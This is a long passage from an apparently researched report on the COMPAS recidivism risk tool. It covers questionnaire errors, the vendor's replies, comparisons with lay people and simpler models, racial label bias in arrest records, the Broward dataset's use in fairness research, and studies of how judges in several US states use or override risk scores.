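Some mistakes are likely because the questionnaire is long. If 1 per cent of answers were wrong and errors were independent, about 75 per cent of forms with 137 items would contain at least one error, and about 40 per cent would contain two or more. Rudin and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic in suggesting that this error rate could leave several wrong answers on almost everyone's form. Most of the items don't affect the risk scores, but about 23 per cent of people would still have at least one error among the 26 items behind the violent score.

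Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after someone made a mistake on his COMPAS form. He noticed it only after the decision, and he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. His case shows a weakness in the reasoning in *Loomis*, because a person who can check every answer on the form may still be unable to prove that a wrong answer affected the score.

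### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, researchers at equivant, replied to Rudin and colleagues in 2020. They wrote that the formula in the guide was a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and that details of how the company transforms variables were beyond its scope. In their rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues noted that the "informal description" was an equation, which practitioners and reporters could easily read as they had. They also took the comment about transforming variables as a sign that COMPAS transforms age nonlinearly. On age, the reply mostly supports the reconstruction.

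Jackson and Mendoza had a stronger objection on criminal history. COMPAS counts arrests, but Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, and one arrest can lead to several charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a clearer lower edge and now thought cleaner data might reveal how the score depends on criminal history. Their original finding of a weak relationship is therefore much less certain than their finding about age.

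Jackson and Mendoza also objected that the tests of age always included age at first arrest, which is closely related to current age, so leaving out current age might make little difference even if it still affected the remainder. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and found none.

The company said that every agency using its instruments has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. The people being scored do not have that access. Rudin and colleagues wrote that the company also described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a small number of transformed inputs, and was trying to make the model public under a patent. They asked why courts needed a private company for such a simple model.

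### Comparing COMPAS with people and simpler rules

Secrecy would be easier to justify if COMPAS predicted much better than the alternatives. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether it does in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), the article that drew equivant's objection about the "137 inputs". They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of Broward County defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and prior record.

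On average, lay participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. When Dressel and Farid combined the participants' answers, the crowd did slightly better than COMPAS, according to Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*. The participants' errors also had a racial pattern similar to COMPAS's.

Dressel and Farid then built a statistical model from the seven facts in the descriptions. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the model was right 66.6 per cent of the time, compared with 65.4 per cent for COMPAS. A model with only two facts, age and the number of previous convictions, was almost identical to COMPAS in accuracy and bias.

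Equivant suggested that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their two-factor model on the same sample, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. This is unlikely to explain much of the result, because a model with two inputs can't closely fit chance patterns in thousands of records. But their model did have the advantage of being built from Broward County data, while Northpointe had built COMPAS using data from people elsewhere. Equivant also argued that matching COMPAS was a sign of the tool's quality, since its AUC of about 0.70 met the usual standard, which may be true but doesn't justify keeping the formula secret.

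Accuracy is also a crude measure here. With Barenstein's correction to ProPublica's data, COMPAS is right for about 65 per cent of Black and white defendants combined, compared with 62 per cent for simply predicting that nobody would reoffend.

### When algorithms did better

The 2018 experiment may have made the task easier than it is in a courtroom. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, objected that participants saw only facts that help predict reoffending, and learned after every answer whether they were right. Judges see a lot of irrelevant information and rarely find out what happened later. Holsinger and colleagues also noted that COMPAS's small lead over individual participants was statistically significant. They were less convincing when they suggested that a $5 bonus for accuracy might have led participants to look up the causes of reoffending.

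In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested the more serious objections with 645 new participants. They gave feedback to only some of them, and asked for a probability instead of a yes or no. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for two outcomes in Broward County. For participants who received feedback, it counts only the last 10 of their 50 answers, after they had time to learn.

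| Outcome | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Researchers' model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 64 | 62 | 65 | 68 |
| New violent arrest | 83 | 60 | 89 | 89 |

The first row largely repeats the 2018 result. In the second, people did much worse, especially without feedback. Only 11 per cent of these defendants had a new violent arrest. The instructions repeatedly told participants this, but they still overestimated the risk. COMPAS was 89 per cent accurate, but predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would have been equally accurate.

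Ranking people by risk is a better test. Lin and colleagues used records from two other states that had adopted a different instrument, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). Some participants saw short descriptions like those in the original experiment. Others saw 10 additional facts, such as whether a drinking problem interfered with the person's work. With the extra facts, the researchers' model ranked people more accurately, but the participants improved little.

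In one state, 58 per cent of the people who went back to prison were in the half of the group that participants with the longer descriptions considered riskiest, barely more than a random half would contain. The figure was 74 per cent for the LSI-R and 80 per cent for the researchers' model. In the other state, the three figures were closer, at 57, 62 and 66 per cent. Algorithms therefore had the clearest advantage when there was more information to combine, no feedback and a low rate of reoffending.

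Farid told Scientific American that Lin and colleagues had taken the feedback in his experiment too literally, because judges and parole officers build up knowledge over years. Neither experiment tested that knowledge, since the participants were members of the public. The replication is a good reason to use a statistical tool, but not necessarily COMPAS. In these comparisons, the researchers' own model did as well as the commercial tools or better, and anyone could inspect it.

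The comparison also matters in disputes over expert testimony. US courts can exclude expert testimony if it only tells jurors or judges what they could work out for themselves. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* notes that several commentators have used the 2018 result to argue that risk instruments are no more accurate than lay people.

### Neighbourhood data and the racial gap

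Outsiders can also test whether a type of information is worth using, even if they don't know how COMPAS uses it. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, matched Broward County defendants' addresses to census tracts, which are small areas with published data on race and poverty. Jabri then added neighbourhood information to models that already included each defendant's charges and criminal history.

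Adding neighbourhoods to the models made almost no difference to how well they predicted reoffending, changing the share of correct predictions by between −0.03 and 0.04 percentage points. But neighbourhoods accounted for 19 to 24 per cent of the gap in COMPAS scores between Black and white defendants, and for 9 to 19 per cent of the gap between people who used a public defender and those who did not. Adding them also led the models to overpredict reoffending more often for Black defendants and less often for white defendants.

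This does not mean that COMPAS uses addresses. The COMPAS questionnaire asks about crime in the person's neighbourhood, but the published inputs to the recidivism score do not include those answers. Where people live is also related to their work, schooling and arrests, so neighbourhoods in Jabri's model may partly stand in for answers missing from the data. Rudin and colleagues make the same objection to other attempts to explain the scores from incomplete data. The finding about accuracy is more secure, and it suggests that a county building its own tool could leave out neighbourhood data and lose almost no accuracy.

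### The limits of an audit without the formula

Without knowing the formula's weights, an auditor who has defendants' scores and later arrest records can measure error rates, calibration and AUC for each race, and can check whether a simpler rule predicts as well. Working out why the scores differ is much harder, because many formulas can produce nearly the same scores. Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici showed in 2019 how to search among all the models that closely imitate COMPAS for those that depend most and least on race. Their method gives a range of possible explanations but cannot identify the real one.

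Rodríguez needed to know what his score would have been if one answer had been different. He can't learn that from an average for thousands of people. But if agencies have full access to the scoring process, as the company says, they could correct a disputed answer and recalculate the score without publishing the formula. Researchers who wanted to know how much each input contributes to the racial gap would need more, ideally the formula and the answers for a large sample of people. Even then, they would not know whether the arrests used to build and test COMPAS were an equally good record of crime for each race.

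## Arrest records as a measure of crime

Northpointe built the general COMPAS score to predict new arrests, and ProPublica and its critics tested it against new arrests or charges. None of them could observe crime itself. If police catch offenders of one race more often than offenders of another, the records contain label bias, meaning that the gap between recorded and actual crime differs between groups. Label bias would affect every measure in the dispute, including the base rates that Northpointe's defence depends on.

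### From a police stop to a line in a data file

An offence enters the records only if someone reports it or an officer notices it. Officers notice more in the places where they spend more time, and they choose whom to search. According to The Sentencing Project, an American research and advocacy group, police search 6.2 per cent of the Black drivers they pull over and 3.6 per cent of the white drivers. They are often less likely to find drugs or weapons when they search Black drivers. Suppose that 5 per cent of drivers in each group carried drugs, and that police searched at random and always found them. Police would then catch 31 of every 10,000 Black drivers they stopped and 18 of every 10,000 white drivers.

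An officer needs only probable cause to make an arrest, which means a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed a crime. American police make about 11 million arrests a year. Roberts (2018), in *Arrests as Guilt*, points out that some arrests never lead to a prosecution and some prosecutions end without a conviction. ProPublica's definition of reoffending did not require a conviction. Counting only convictions would remove some mistaken arrests, but it would still miss crimes that police never discovered. It would also make the outcome depend on prosecutors' choices and plea bargains.

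Officers also record each person's race, sometimes inconsistently. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of criminal justice data in which officers' racial labels were inconsistent for every group except people recorded as Black. Such errors could make comparisons between white and Hispanic defendants in Broward County less accurate. Researchers usually can't detect these errors from the file, though a defendant may know that their own record is wrong.

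Arrests are also an input to many risk scores, so the same bias can enter twice. Bao and colleagues quote Mayson, who recalled working as a public defender in New Orleans. In Mayson's account, three past arrests were little evidence that a Black man was dangerous, because police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", but they suggested that a white man was dangerous. A formula that only counts arrests would treat the two men alike. Testing it against later arrests might not reveal the mistake, since police could keep arresting the Black man for trivial things.

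### How a calibrated score can misstate offending

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 300 reoffenders, a rate of 30 per cent. Police arrest 40 per cent of the reoffenders in the lightly policed group and 60 per cent in the heavily policed group. Arrest records then show 120 reoffenders in the first group and 180 in the second, for base rates of 12 and 18 per cent.

A developer uses these records to build a tool that gives each person either a 10 or a 30 per cent chance of arrest. In both groups, the predicted rates exactly match the actual arrest rates. The table is based on the assumption that, within each group, police are equally likely to catch offenders with low and high scores.

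| Group | Score | People | Arrested | Offended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly policed | 10% | 900 | 90 (10%) | 225 (25%) |
| Lightly policed | 30% | 100 | 30 (30%) | 75 (75%) |
| Heavily policed | 10% | 600 | 60 (10%) | 100 (17%) |
| Heavily policed | 30% | 400 | 120 (30%) | 200 (50%) |

The tool passes a calibration test, but people with the higher score have a 75 per cent chance of offending in the lightly policed group and a 50 per cent chance in the heavily policed one. If a judge detained everyone with the higher score, 25 of those jailed from the lightly policed group and 200 of those jailed from the heavily policed group would not have offended.

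An auditor using ProPublica's method would see a problem, because among people with no new arrest, 8 per cent of the lightly policed group and 34 per cent of the heavily policed group have the higher score. The developer could reply, as Northpointe did, that different base rates naturally produce such a gap. That would be mathematically correct but misleading, because the groups offended equally often. Equalising the error rates in the arrest data would not reliably solve the problem, since those rates count every offender whom police missed as a person who did not reoffend.

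Label bias may not have the same effect in Broward County as in the example. If everyone there with a new charge had offended, and Black and white defendants had offended equally often, the gap in Barenstein's corrected base rates would mean that Black offenders were about 1.4 times as likely as white offenders to enter the records. A smaller difference in that likelihood would explain part of the gap. If police caught Black offenders less often than white offenders, the records would understate the gap in offending.

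### Drug offences, minor offences and violence

Drug arrests are a poor measure of racial differences in offending. Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at roughly similar rates, according to The Sentencing Project, but about one in four people arrested for drug offences is Black, compared with 14 per cent of the population. On those figures, a Black person is about twice as likely as a non-Black person to be arrested for drugs.

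Some of these arrests are for selling drugs, so comparing rates of use is not enough. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite a Seattle study that used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Police were more likely to arrest Black people who delivered drugs than white people who did, because they concentrated their resources in particular areas. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding, and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. ProPublica did not count traffic tickets, but the study is useful because its measure of offending did not come from the police.

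There is good evidence, however, that homicide arrests reflect real differences between racial groups. In 2020 Black Americans were 9.3 times as likely as white Americans to be homicide victims, after adjusting for age, and this figure does not depend on whom police choose to arrest. Because most homicide victims are killed by someone of their own race, The Sentencing Project concludes that Black Americans also commit homicide at a higher rate, which it attributes to concentrated urban poverty. Police could still be better at catching killers of one race than another.

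Many researchers assume that arrests for other violent crimes are also fairly reliable, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues relied on this when they estimated the harm from equalizing error rates. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the assumption in 2021 with police reports of violent crimes in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. The reports include incidents that did not lead to an arrest, so the researchers could compare arrest rates for Black and white offenders. The size and direction of the racial differences depended on the characteristics of the crime. Arrests for violence are not a neutral measure, but the errors do not always make Black people look more dangerous.

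Fogliato and colleagues also warned that the reports were of limited use for correcting risk scores. According to Bao and colleagues, the results changed with the sample, which suggested that the statistical model was wrong. The data also leave out violence that nobody reported to the police.

Most of the reoffending in the Broward records was non-violent, and arrest is a weaker measure of non-violent crime than of violent crime. ProPublica's best-known result, which concerns the general score, depends heavily on these non-violent offences.

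Records of missed court dates have a similar problem. Courts can detain people to stop them from fleeing, but the data usually don't distinguish fleeing from other failures to appear. Bao and colleagues cite surveys in which people missed court because of work, transport or scheduling, all of which vary with race and class. A tool trained on these records may label someone a flight risk when a text message or free childcare at the courthouse would have been enough to get them to court.

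Researchers have no simple way to remove the bias from arrest records. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) describes the usual approach, which is to estimate how much of a racial gap in arrests comes from differences in crime and treat the remainder as discrimination. But the remainder also includes any error in the estimate of crime. Asking people about their own offences can fill some gaps in the records, but people may lie or decline to answer.

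Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a method for estimating unobserved offences and the bias they cause in risk scores. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed the research on race and arrest and found that most tests for algorithmic bias treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. They describe several ways in which biased arrests could distort a score, but report that few researchers have tried to measure the size of the effect. The Broward studies therefore provide much better evidence about how COMPAS predicts arrests than about how it predicts crime.

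### When more information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that adding information to a model can make its predictions worse when the recorded outcome is biased, although developers often assume that it will either help or do no harm. The researchers were particularly interested in whether a tool that already uses past arrests should also use neighbourhood information.

Suppose Alan and Bob were each arrested three times in the past five years. Police catch 60 per cent of offences in Alan's neighbourhood and 30 per cent in Bob's, so Alan probably committed about 5 offences and Bob about 10. Suppose also that the average for people like them is 6, and that both men's offending moves halfway towards that average over the next five years. Alan will commit 5.5 offences and Bob 8, but police will arrest Alan 3.3 times and Bob 2.4 times. A tool trained on arrests would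 give Alan a higher score because of his neighbourhood, although he is likely to commit fewer offences.

The theorem compares two estimates based on arrests. The simple estimate is the arrest rate among people with the same information in the tool, and the complex estimate is the arrest rate among those who also share a neighbourhood. If the complex estimate is unrelated or negatively related to offending among people with the same information in the tool, the simple estimate predicts offending with a mean squared error no larger than the complex estimate's. Adding the neighbourhood makes the estimates vary more from person to person, which improves accuracy only if the extra variation follows real differences in offending.

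In many cases, developers can follow a simple rule, which is to leave out a piece of information if, among people who are otherwise alike, it is associated with more arrests but less crime, or with fewer arrests but more crime. However, developers can measure only the association with arrests, and usually have to assume how the information relates to crime. If arrests differ from offending only by random error unrelated to the inputs, the usual advice to include more information is correct.

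Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained a simple model to predict rearrest from age and the number of past arrests. A second model also used whether the latest arrest was made in a police district with a disproportionate number of arrests.

The researchers simulated reoffending because nobody knew who had really reoffended. Their formula used age, past arrests and a neighbourhood effect that they could vary. It gives a 30-year-old with two past arrests a 43 per cent chance of offending outside a heavily policed district, and a 31 per cent chance inside one if the neighbourhood effect is −0.5. The simple model ranked people better whenever the effect was negative, and the model with neighbourhoods did better when it was sufficiently positive. The experiment can't show what the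 effect is in the county. It also isn't evidence that tools should ignore criminal history, because both models used past arrests.

Still, these results strengthen Jabri's case for leaving neighbourhood data out of risk scores in Broward County. Such data barely helped predict rearrest there, and if they are misleading about crime, omitting them would make the scores more accurate.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues were able to test the idea against a better outcome measure in healthcare. Hospitals use algorithms to choose patients for extra care, often by predicting how much their treatment will cost. Cost is a biased measure of need because Black patients have less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients. The researchers trained two models to predict cost. One used 128 facts about current health, and the other added past costs and demographic details, for a total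 of 150. The smaller model identified more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

### How a score can change later records

A high score can lead to decisions that raise the person's next score. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high score, the defendant may lose their job. Movva cites studies that found pretrial detention increased convictions and recidivism and reduced employment. COMPAS counts problems with work, and its violent score also counts failures under supervision. An officer who watches someone closely because of a high score will notice more missed appointments, so that person's next score could be higher than the score of someone who behaved the same way under looser supervision.

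*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) uses an urn to model how a person's earlier risk labels affect later ones. The urn starts with one blue ball, which stands for a high-risk label, and one red ball, which stands for a low-risk label. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of a high-risk label starts at 50 per cent. For the second assessment, it rises to two in three if the first label was high and falls to one in three if it was low. Early labels matter most because each added ball changes the mix less as the urn fills up.

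The results depend heavily on the strength of the feedback. If each label adds a tenth of a ball, one high-risk label raises the chance of another from 50 to only 52 per cent, and most people stay near the middle. If each label adds ten balls, the chance rises to 92 per cent, and people who began with identical risks mostly end up near 0 or 100 per cent, depending on luck in their first few assessments.

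Laufer warns that a tiny initial bias could grow into a visible difference between groups. But the basic urn does not produce this on average, because a high-risk label raises one person's chance by as much as a low-risk label lowers another's. If two groups began with average chances of 50 and 52 per cent, the expected gap would still be 2 percentage points after a hundred assessments. For the gap to widen, something else must happen, such as police watching high-scoring Black people more closely than high-scoring white people.

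The model is purely theoretical and leaves out ageing, which lowers COMPAS scores and so works against the feedback. A high score that leads to detention may also look like a false alarm, because a person in jail can't commit crimes outside. ProPublica tried to account for this by subtracting time in custody. Laufer is right, though, that most validation studies can't show whether the effects of repeated scoring build up over a lifetime, because they compare one score with only one or two years of arrests.

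### The Broward file as a test of fairness methods

ProPublica's data became popular with computer scientists who had little interest in Broward County. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes COMPAS as one of the three most common datasets in fairness research. Researchers typically propose a method for making predictions fairer, apply it to the data and report that it reduces a racial gap. *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures* (2020), for example, treats the recidivism recorded in the data as "ground truth".

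Bao and colleagues, who include criminal justice researchers as well as computer scientists, argue that researchers should stop using the file as a general-purpose test, mainly because nobody knows the true outcomes. A method that makes predictions of arrest look fairer could make predictions of crime less fair, and researchers couldn't tell from the file. The same problem limits some of the results on rival fairness measures. Elzayn and Goldin, Benger and Ligett, and Matsui Smola and Smola tested their methods on COMPAS data. Their proofs don't depend on those data, but their numerical results describe recorded arrests.

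Bao and colleagues also list faults specific to the file, including the surplus of reoffenders that Barenstein found. Another fault could arise if ProPublica removed people whom judges had detained and most of them had high scores. The remaining defendants would then have a narrower range of scores, which can distort estimates of how well the tool predicts.

Their other complaints about the file are less convincing. They object to the two-year follow-up because it includes arrests after the original case closed, when a pretrial score no longer applies. This matters for research on pretrial release, but Northpointe designed the general scale to predict arrests over two years. They also argue that dividing people into low and high risk is misleading because even the riskiest people have low rearrest rates. Their example comes from a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment. In Kentucky,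 26 per cent of people with the highest scores on that tool were rearrested. The figure for people who scored 10 on COMPAS was 81 per cent before Barenstein's correction.

Researchers who know little about courts can also misunderstand the data. One of Bao's co-authors reviewed several papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the desirable result for a defendant because it is labeled "positive" in the data. Others treat a grant of bail as a good outcome, although many defendants stay in jail because they can't afford to pay.

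Academic incentives help explain why such mistakes persist. Conference reviewers expect a new method to beat earlier ones on the same data. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment, while getting better court records can take months or years. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the concerns of Bao and colleagues but still uses the COMPAS data to allow comparison with earlier work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) credits the data with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness but questions its continued use for every kind of fairness study.

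The file may give unreliable results even as a technical test. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, individual models trained on the COMPAS data had very different error rates for each group. Combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, without any method designed to equalise the rates. A researcher who compares only a few models could therefore mistake chance variation for unfairness, or wrongly credit a new method with removing unfairness. The researchers trained their own models, so the result does not show that the gap in COMPAS's scores was due to chance.

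Bao and colleagues recommend carefully designed simulations for researchers who only want to test a method. In a simulation, the researcher decides who offends and whom police arrest, and can check whether the method still works when arrests are biased. For research about real courts, they recommend working with people who know how officials collected the data and use the scores.

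## What judges do with the scores

Biased records can distort a COMPAS score, but judges are free to ignore it, so a biased score need not lead to biased decisions. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) cites a Pennsylvania study of an algorithm that helps call screeners decide which reports of child neglect to follow up. The screeners allowed for the algorithm's limitations, and the gap between Black and white children was smaller than it would have been if they had followed it every time. Judges can also make biased decisions with a fair and accurate score, for example by releasing white defendants with a medium score but demanding bail from Black defendants with the same score.

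### Sentencing in Broward County

Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants after Broward County began using COMPAS, but the gap between them grew, and the tool seems to have caused both changes. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compared more than ten thousand court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS, and modelled how judges decided whether to include confinement in a sentence. Judges were much less likely to confine people with low-risk scores than they had been to confine comparable people before COMPAS, and much more likely to confine people with high-risk scores.

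Bahl and colleagues blame the wider gap on racial bias in the scores, but the gap could also grow if the scores were accurate and judges treated equal scores alike. Suppose judges used to confine half of the defendants of each race, and now confine 30 per cent of those labelled low risk and 60 per cent of those labelled higher risk. In ProPublica's data, 59 per cent of Black defendants and 35 per cent of white defendants had the higher-risk label. With those shares, confinement would fall to about 48 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white defendants, creating a gap of 7 points.

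A simulation of pretrial detention had a similar result, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study finds algorithms used appropriately can reduce racial disparities*. Under existing practice, judges detained 31 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of white defendants. A policy based on risk scores would have detained 22 and 10 per cent respectively. The researchers preferred a hybrid policy, in which judges would consider jail only for people charged with violence or domestic violence.

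The Broward study is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the same period could explain its results. If prosecutors started to offer milder plea deals in those years, confinement would have fallen even without COMPAS. The contrast between low and high scores is also hard to interpret, because a judge can learn in the courtroom the same facts about work and drug use that COMPAS uses, even if the court file does not contain them. A judge who never looked at the scores might still be lenient with people who had steady jobs, and those people would tend to have low scores.

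Comparing people just on either side of a cutoff avoids most of these problems. Someone who scores 4 on COMPAS is much like someone who scores 5, but the first is labelled low risk and the second medium. Barenstein mentions a 2018 paper in which the economist Cowgill used this method on ProPublica's data and found that the labels noticeably affected pretrial decisions. Barenstein did not know whether Cowgill had corrected the error in the data.

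### How much a recommendation changes

Researchers know more about Virginia, where the sentencing commission kept detailed records. Virginia wanted to divert 25 per cent of its nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud on their risk of a new felony conviction within three years. If the score was below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing worksheets recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation.

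*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that recommending diversion affected sentencing. People scoring just below the cutoff for a recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for diversion.

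To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared changes in sentencing for people who were eligible for a score with changes for people who were not, such as those convicted of assault. This removes the effect of anything that altered all sentences equally. They found no change in how many eligible people were locked up or for how long, because judges had become more lenient with people who had a ticked box and harsher with people who did not, and the two effects cancelled out. The policy did not reduce crime either, and the share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point.

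Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the sentences that the guidelines recommended, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent after courts adopted it. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them some protection if they were lenient and the person later committed another crime.

The economist Alex Albright has developed this idea into a theory. A recommendation might give judges new information about risk, or it might make a visible mistake less harmful to a judge who followed official advice. Albright could test these explanations in Kentucky, which had scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, and in June 2011 added a recommendation against money bail for lower-risk defendants. Adding a recommendation to an existing score should change nothing if recommendations only inform judges, but it should make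 judges more lenient with lower-risk defendants if recommendations protect them. Albright therefore compared cases above and below the cutoff before and after the change.

Release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in Kentucky that year, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson that The Intercept reported. The increase was larger for people with low or moderate scores, which fits the second theory. But the same reform also required judges to consider the scores, so the rise alone isn't enough to tell which change caused it.

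### The Dane County trial

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, reports that only one research team has tested a score on real judges in a randomised trial. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial score based on nine factors. They randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the PSA's recommendation, so any consistent difference between those cases and the others must have come from the PSA.

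The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation followed it 70 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show that the PSA influenced them, because they may have made many of the same decisions without it. Their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see the recommendation. The result was the same for each race and sex.

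A trial of this size could miss a modest effect. If the two groups were equal in size and the outcome occurred in 30 per cent of cases, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 4 percentage points. The margin would be wider for Black defendants alone. The trial is good evidence against a large effect in Dane County, but it can't rule out a small change in the racial gap.

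### Equal scores, unequal treatment

A 2019 study found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges took a moderate score to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. The state had introduced its reform to reduce reliance on bail, but the racial gap in pretrial release grew.

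Geography also contributed. Stevenson, quoted by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, reports that rural defendants were about 8 percentage points more likely to be detained than urban and suburban ones before the reform, but that this gap then shrank and reversed. Most Black Kentuckians live in cities, so a change that mainly helped rural defendants would widen the racial gap even if no judge treated Black and white defendants differently. Stevenson and Doleac attribute most of Kentucky's growing disparity to such regional differences, and a more accurate score would fix neither this problem nor the previous one.

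In Virginia, the racial gap in sentencing did not measurably change statewide, although the estimates could not rule out a 12 per cent relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. The gap grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, for two reasons. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants for whom the guidelines recommended the same sentence, and judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

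A later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions had similar findings, according to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024). Judges gave low-risk offenders much less jail time when they used the scores, but still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

Changing the score had little visible effect in Virginia or Kentucky, though much of the debate over COMPAS is about how to design a fairer one. Unemployment and marital status were among the four largest contributors to the racial gap in Virginia's scores, and the state later dropped such social and economic factors from the formula. Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending. Kentucky replaced its own tool with the PSA in 2013, and The Intercept reports that this changed neither the number of people released nor the racial gap.

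### Why judges stop using scores

The early effects of a score often fade. By the start of 2016, more than half of Kentucky's initial rise in release without bail had disappeared. Stevenson said that judges were returning to their earlier habits, and the state had no penalty for ignoring the scores. Virginia judges also seemed to rely on scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac took as a sign that the judges did not find them useful.

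Pennsylvania introduced a sentencing risk score in July 2020, but judges hardly used it. Pruss interviewed 23 people about the tool, including 15 judges from five counties. Most of the judges ignored it, calling it "useless" or "a waste of time". Even strong supporters of risk assessment disliked this tool. In an early analysis, the state's sentencing commission also found that the tool had not affected sentences.

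Psychologists often explain such behaviour as distrust of algorithms, but Pruss found three explanations in how the courts were organised:

- **Local habits:** the tool did not recommend a sentence. It only suggested that the judge get more information, usually a presentence report. Some counties already ordered these reports routinely and others rarely did, so judges kept to the local custom.
- **Changes to the design:** after years of public and internal opposition, the commission removed the most controversial parts. An earlier version gave judges a score and showed how the defendant compared with other people. In the final version, judges saw "Additional Information" for people with low or high scores and "NA" for everyone else, so they could not even tell a low score from a high one.
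- **Poor communication:** the commission had trouble getting information about the tool to judges.

Pruss approached 86 judges, and those who agreed to talk probably knew more about risk scores than most judges. That makes their indifference more striking, since judges who knew less were even less likely to be using the tool. Pruss also hired two consultants from a group that campaigns against life imprisonment without parole, one of whom had been in prison. One consultant feared that the score would make judges overlook defendants' personal circumstances, so Pruss added interview questions about which circumstances judges considered. The interviews pointed to different harms, including extra work for probation staff and possibly longer waits in jail before sentencing.

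### Whether overrides improve decisions

Judges sometimes override the recommendations because they think a sentence should reflect blame as well as risk. Being under 30 added 13 points to Virginia's nonviolent risk score, while five or more previous jail or prison terms added only 9. But judges were lenient with many young defendants who had high scores, since youth can also reduce blame. After Virginia adopted the tool, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 percentage points. In the 2024 version of their article, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that always following them would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

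Bail decisions are a better test of whether judges predict well, because the law often limits judges to considering the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that had used a pretrial score for years. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, the researchers tested whether releasing the 70 with the lowest scores instead would have led to fewer missed court dates and arrests. Some of those 70 would be people the judge had detained, so their behaviour on release was unknown. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate it from the behaviour of similar people whom more lenient judges had released.

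One study found that 90 per cent of the judges it examined did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised the rate of pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, from about 16 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides no better than random choices. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only violent offences, so arrests for minor crimes do not explain them.

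The other 10 per cent of judges, about six of the 62 in the study, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they paid more attention to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A court might therefore do better by learning from its best judges than by giving all judges the same freedom to override the algorithm.

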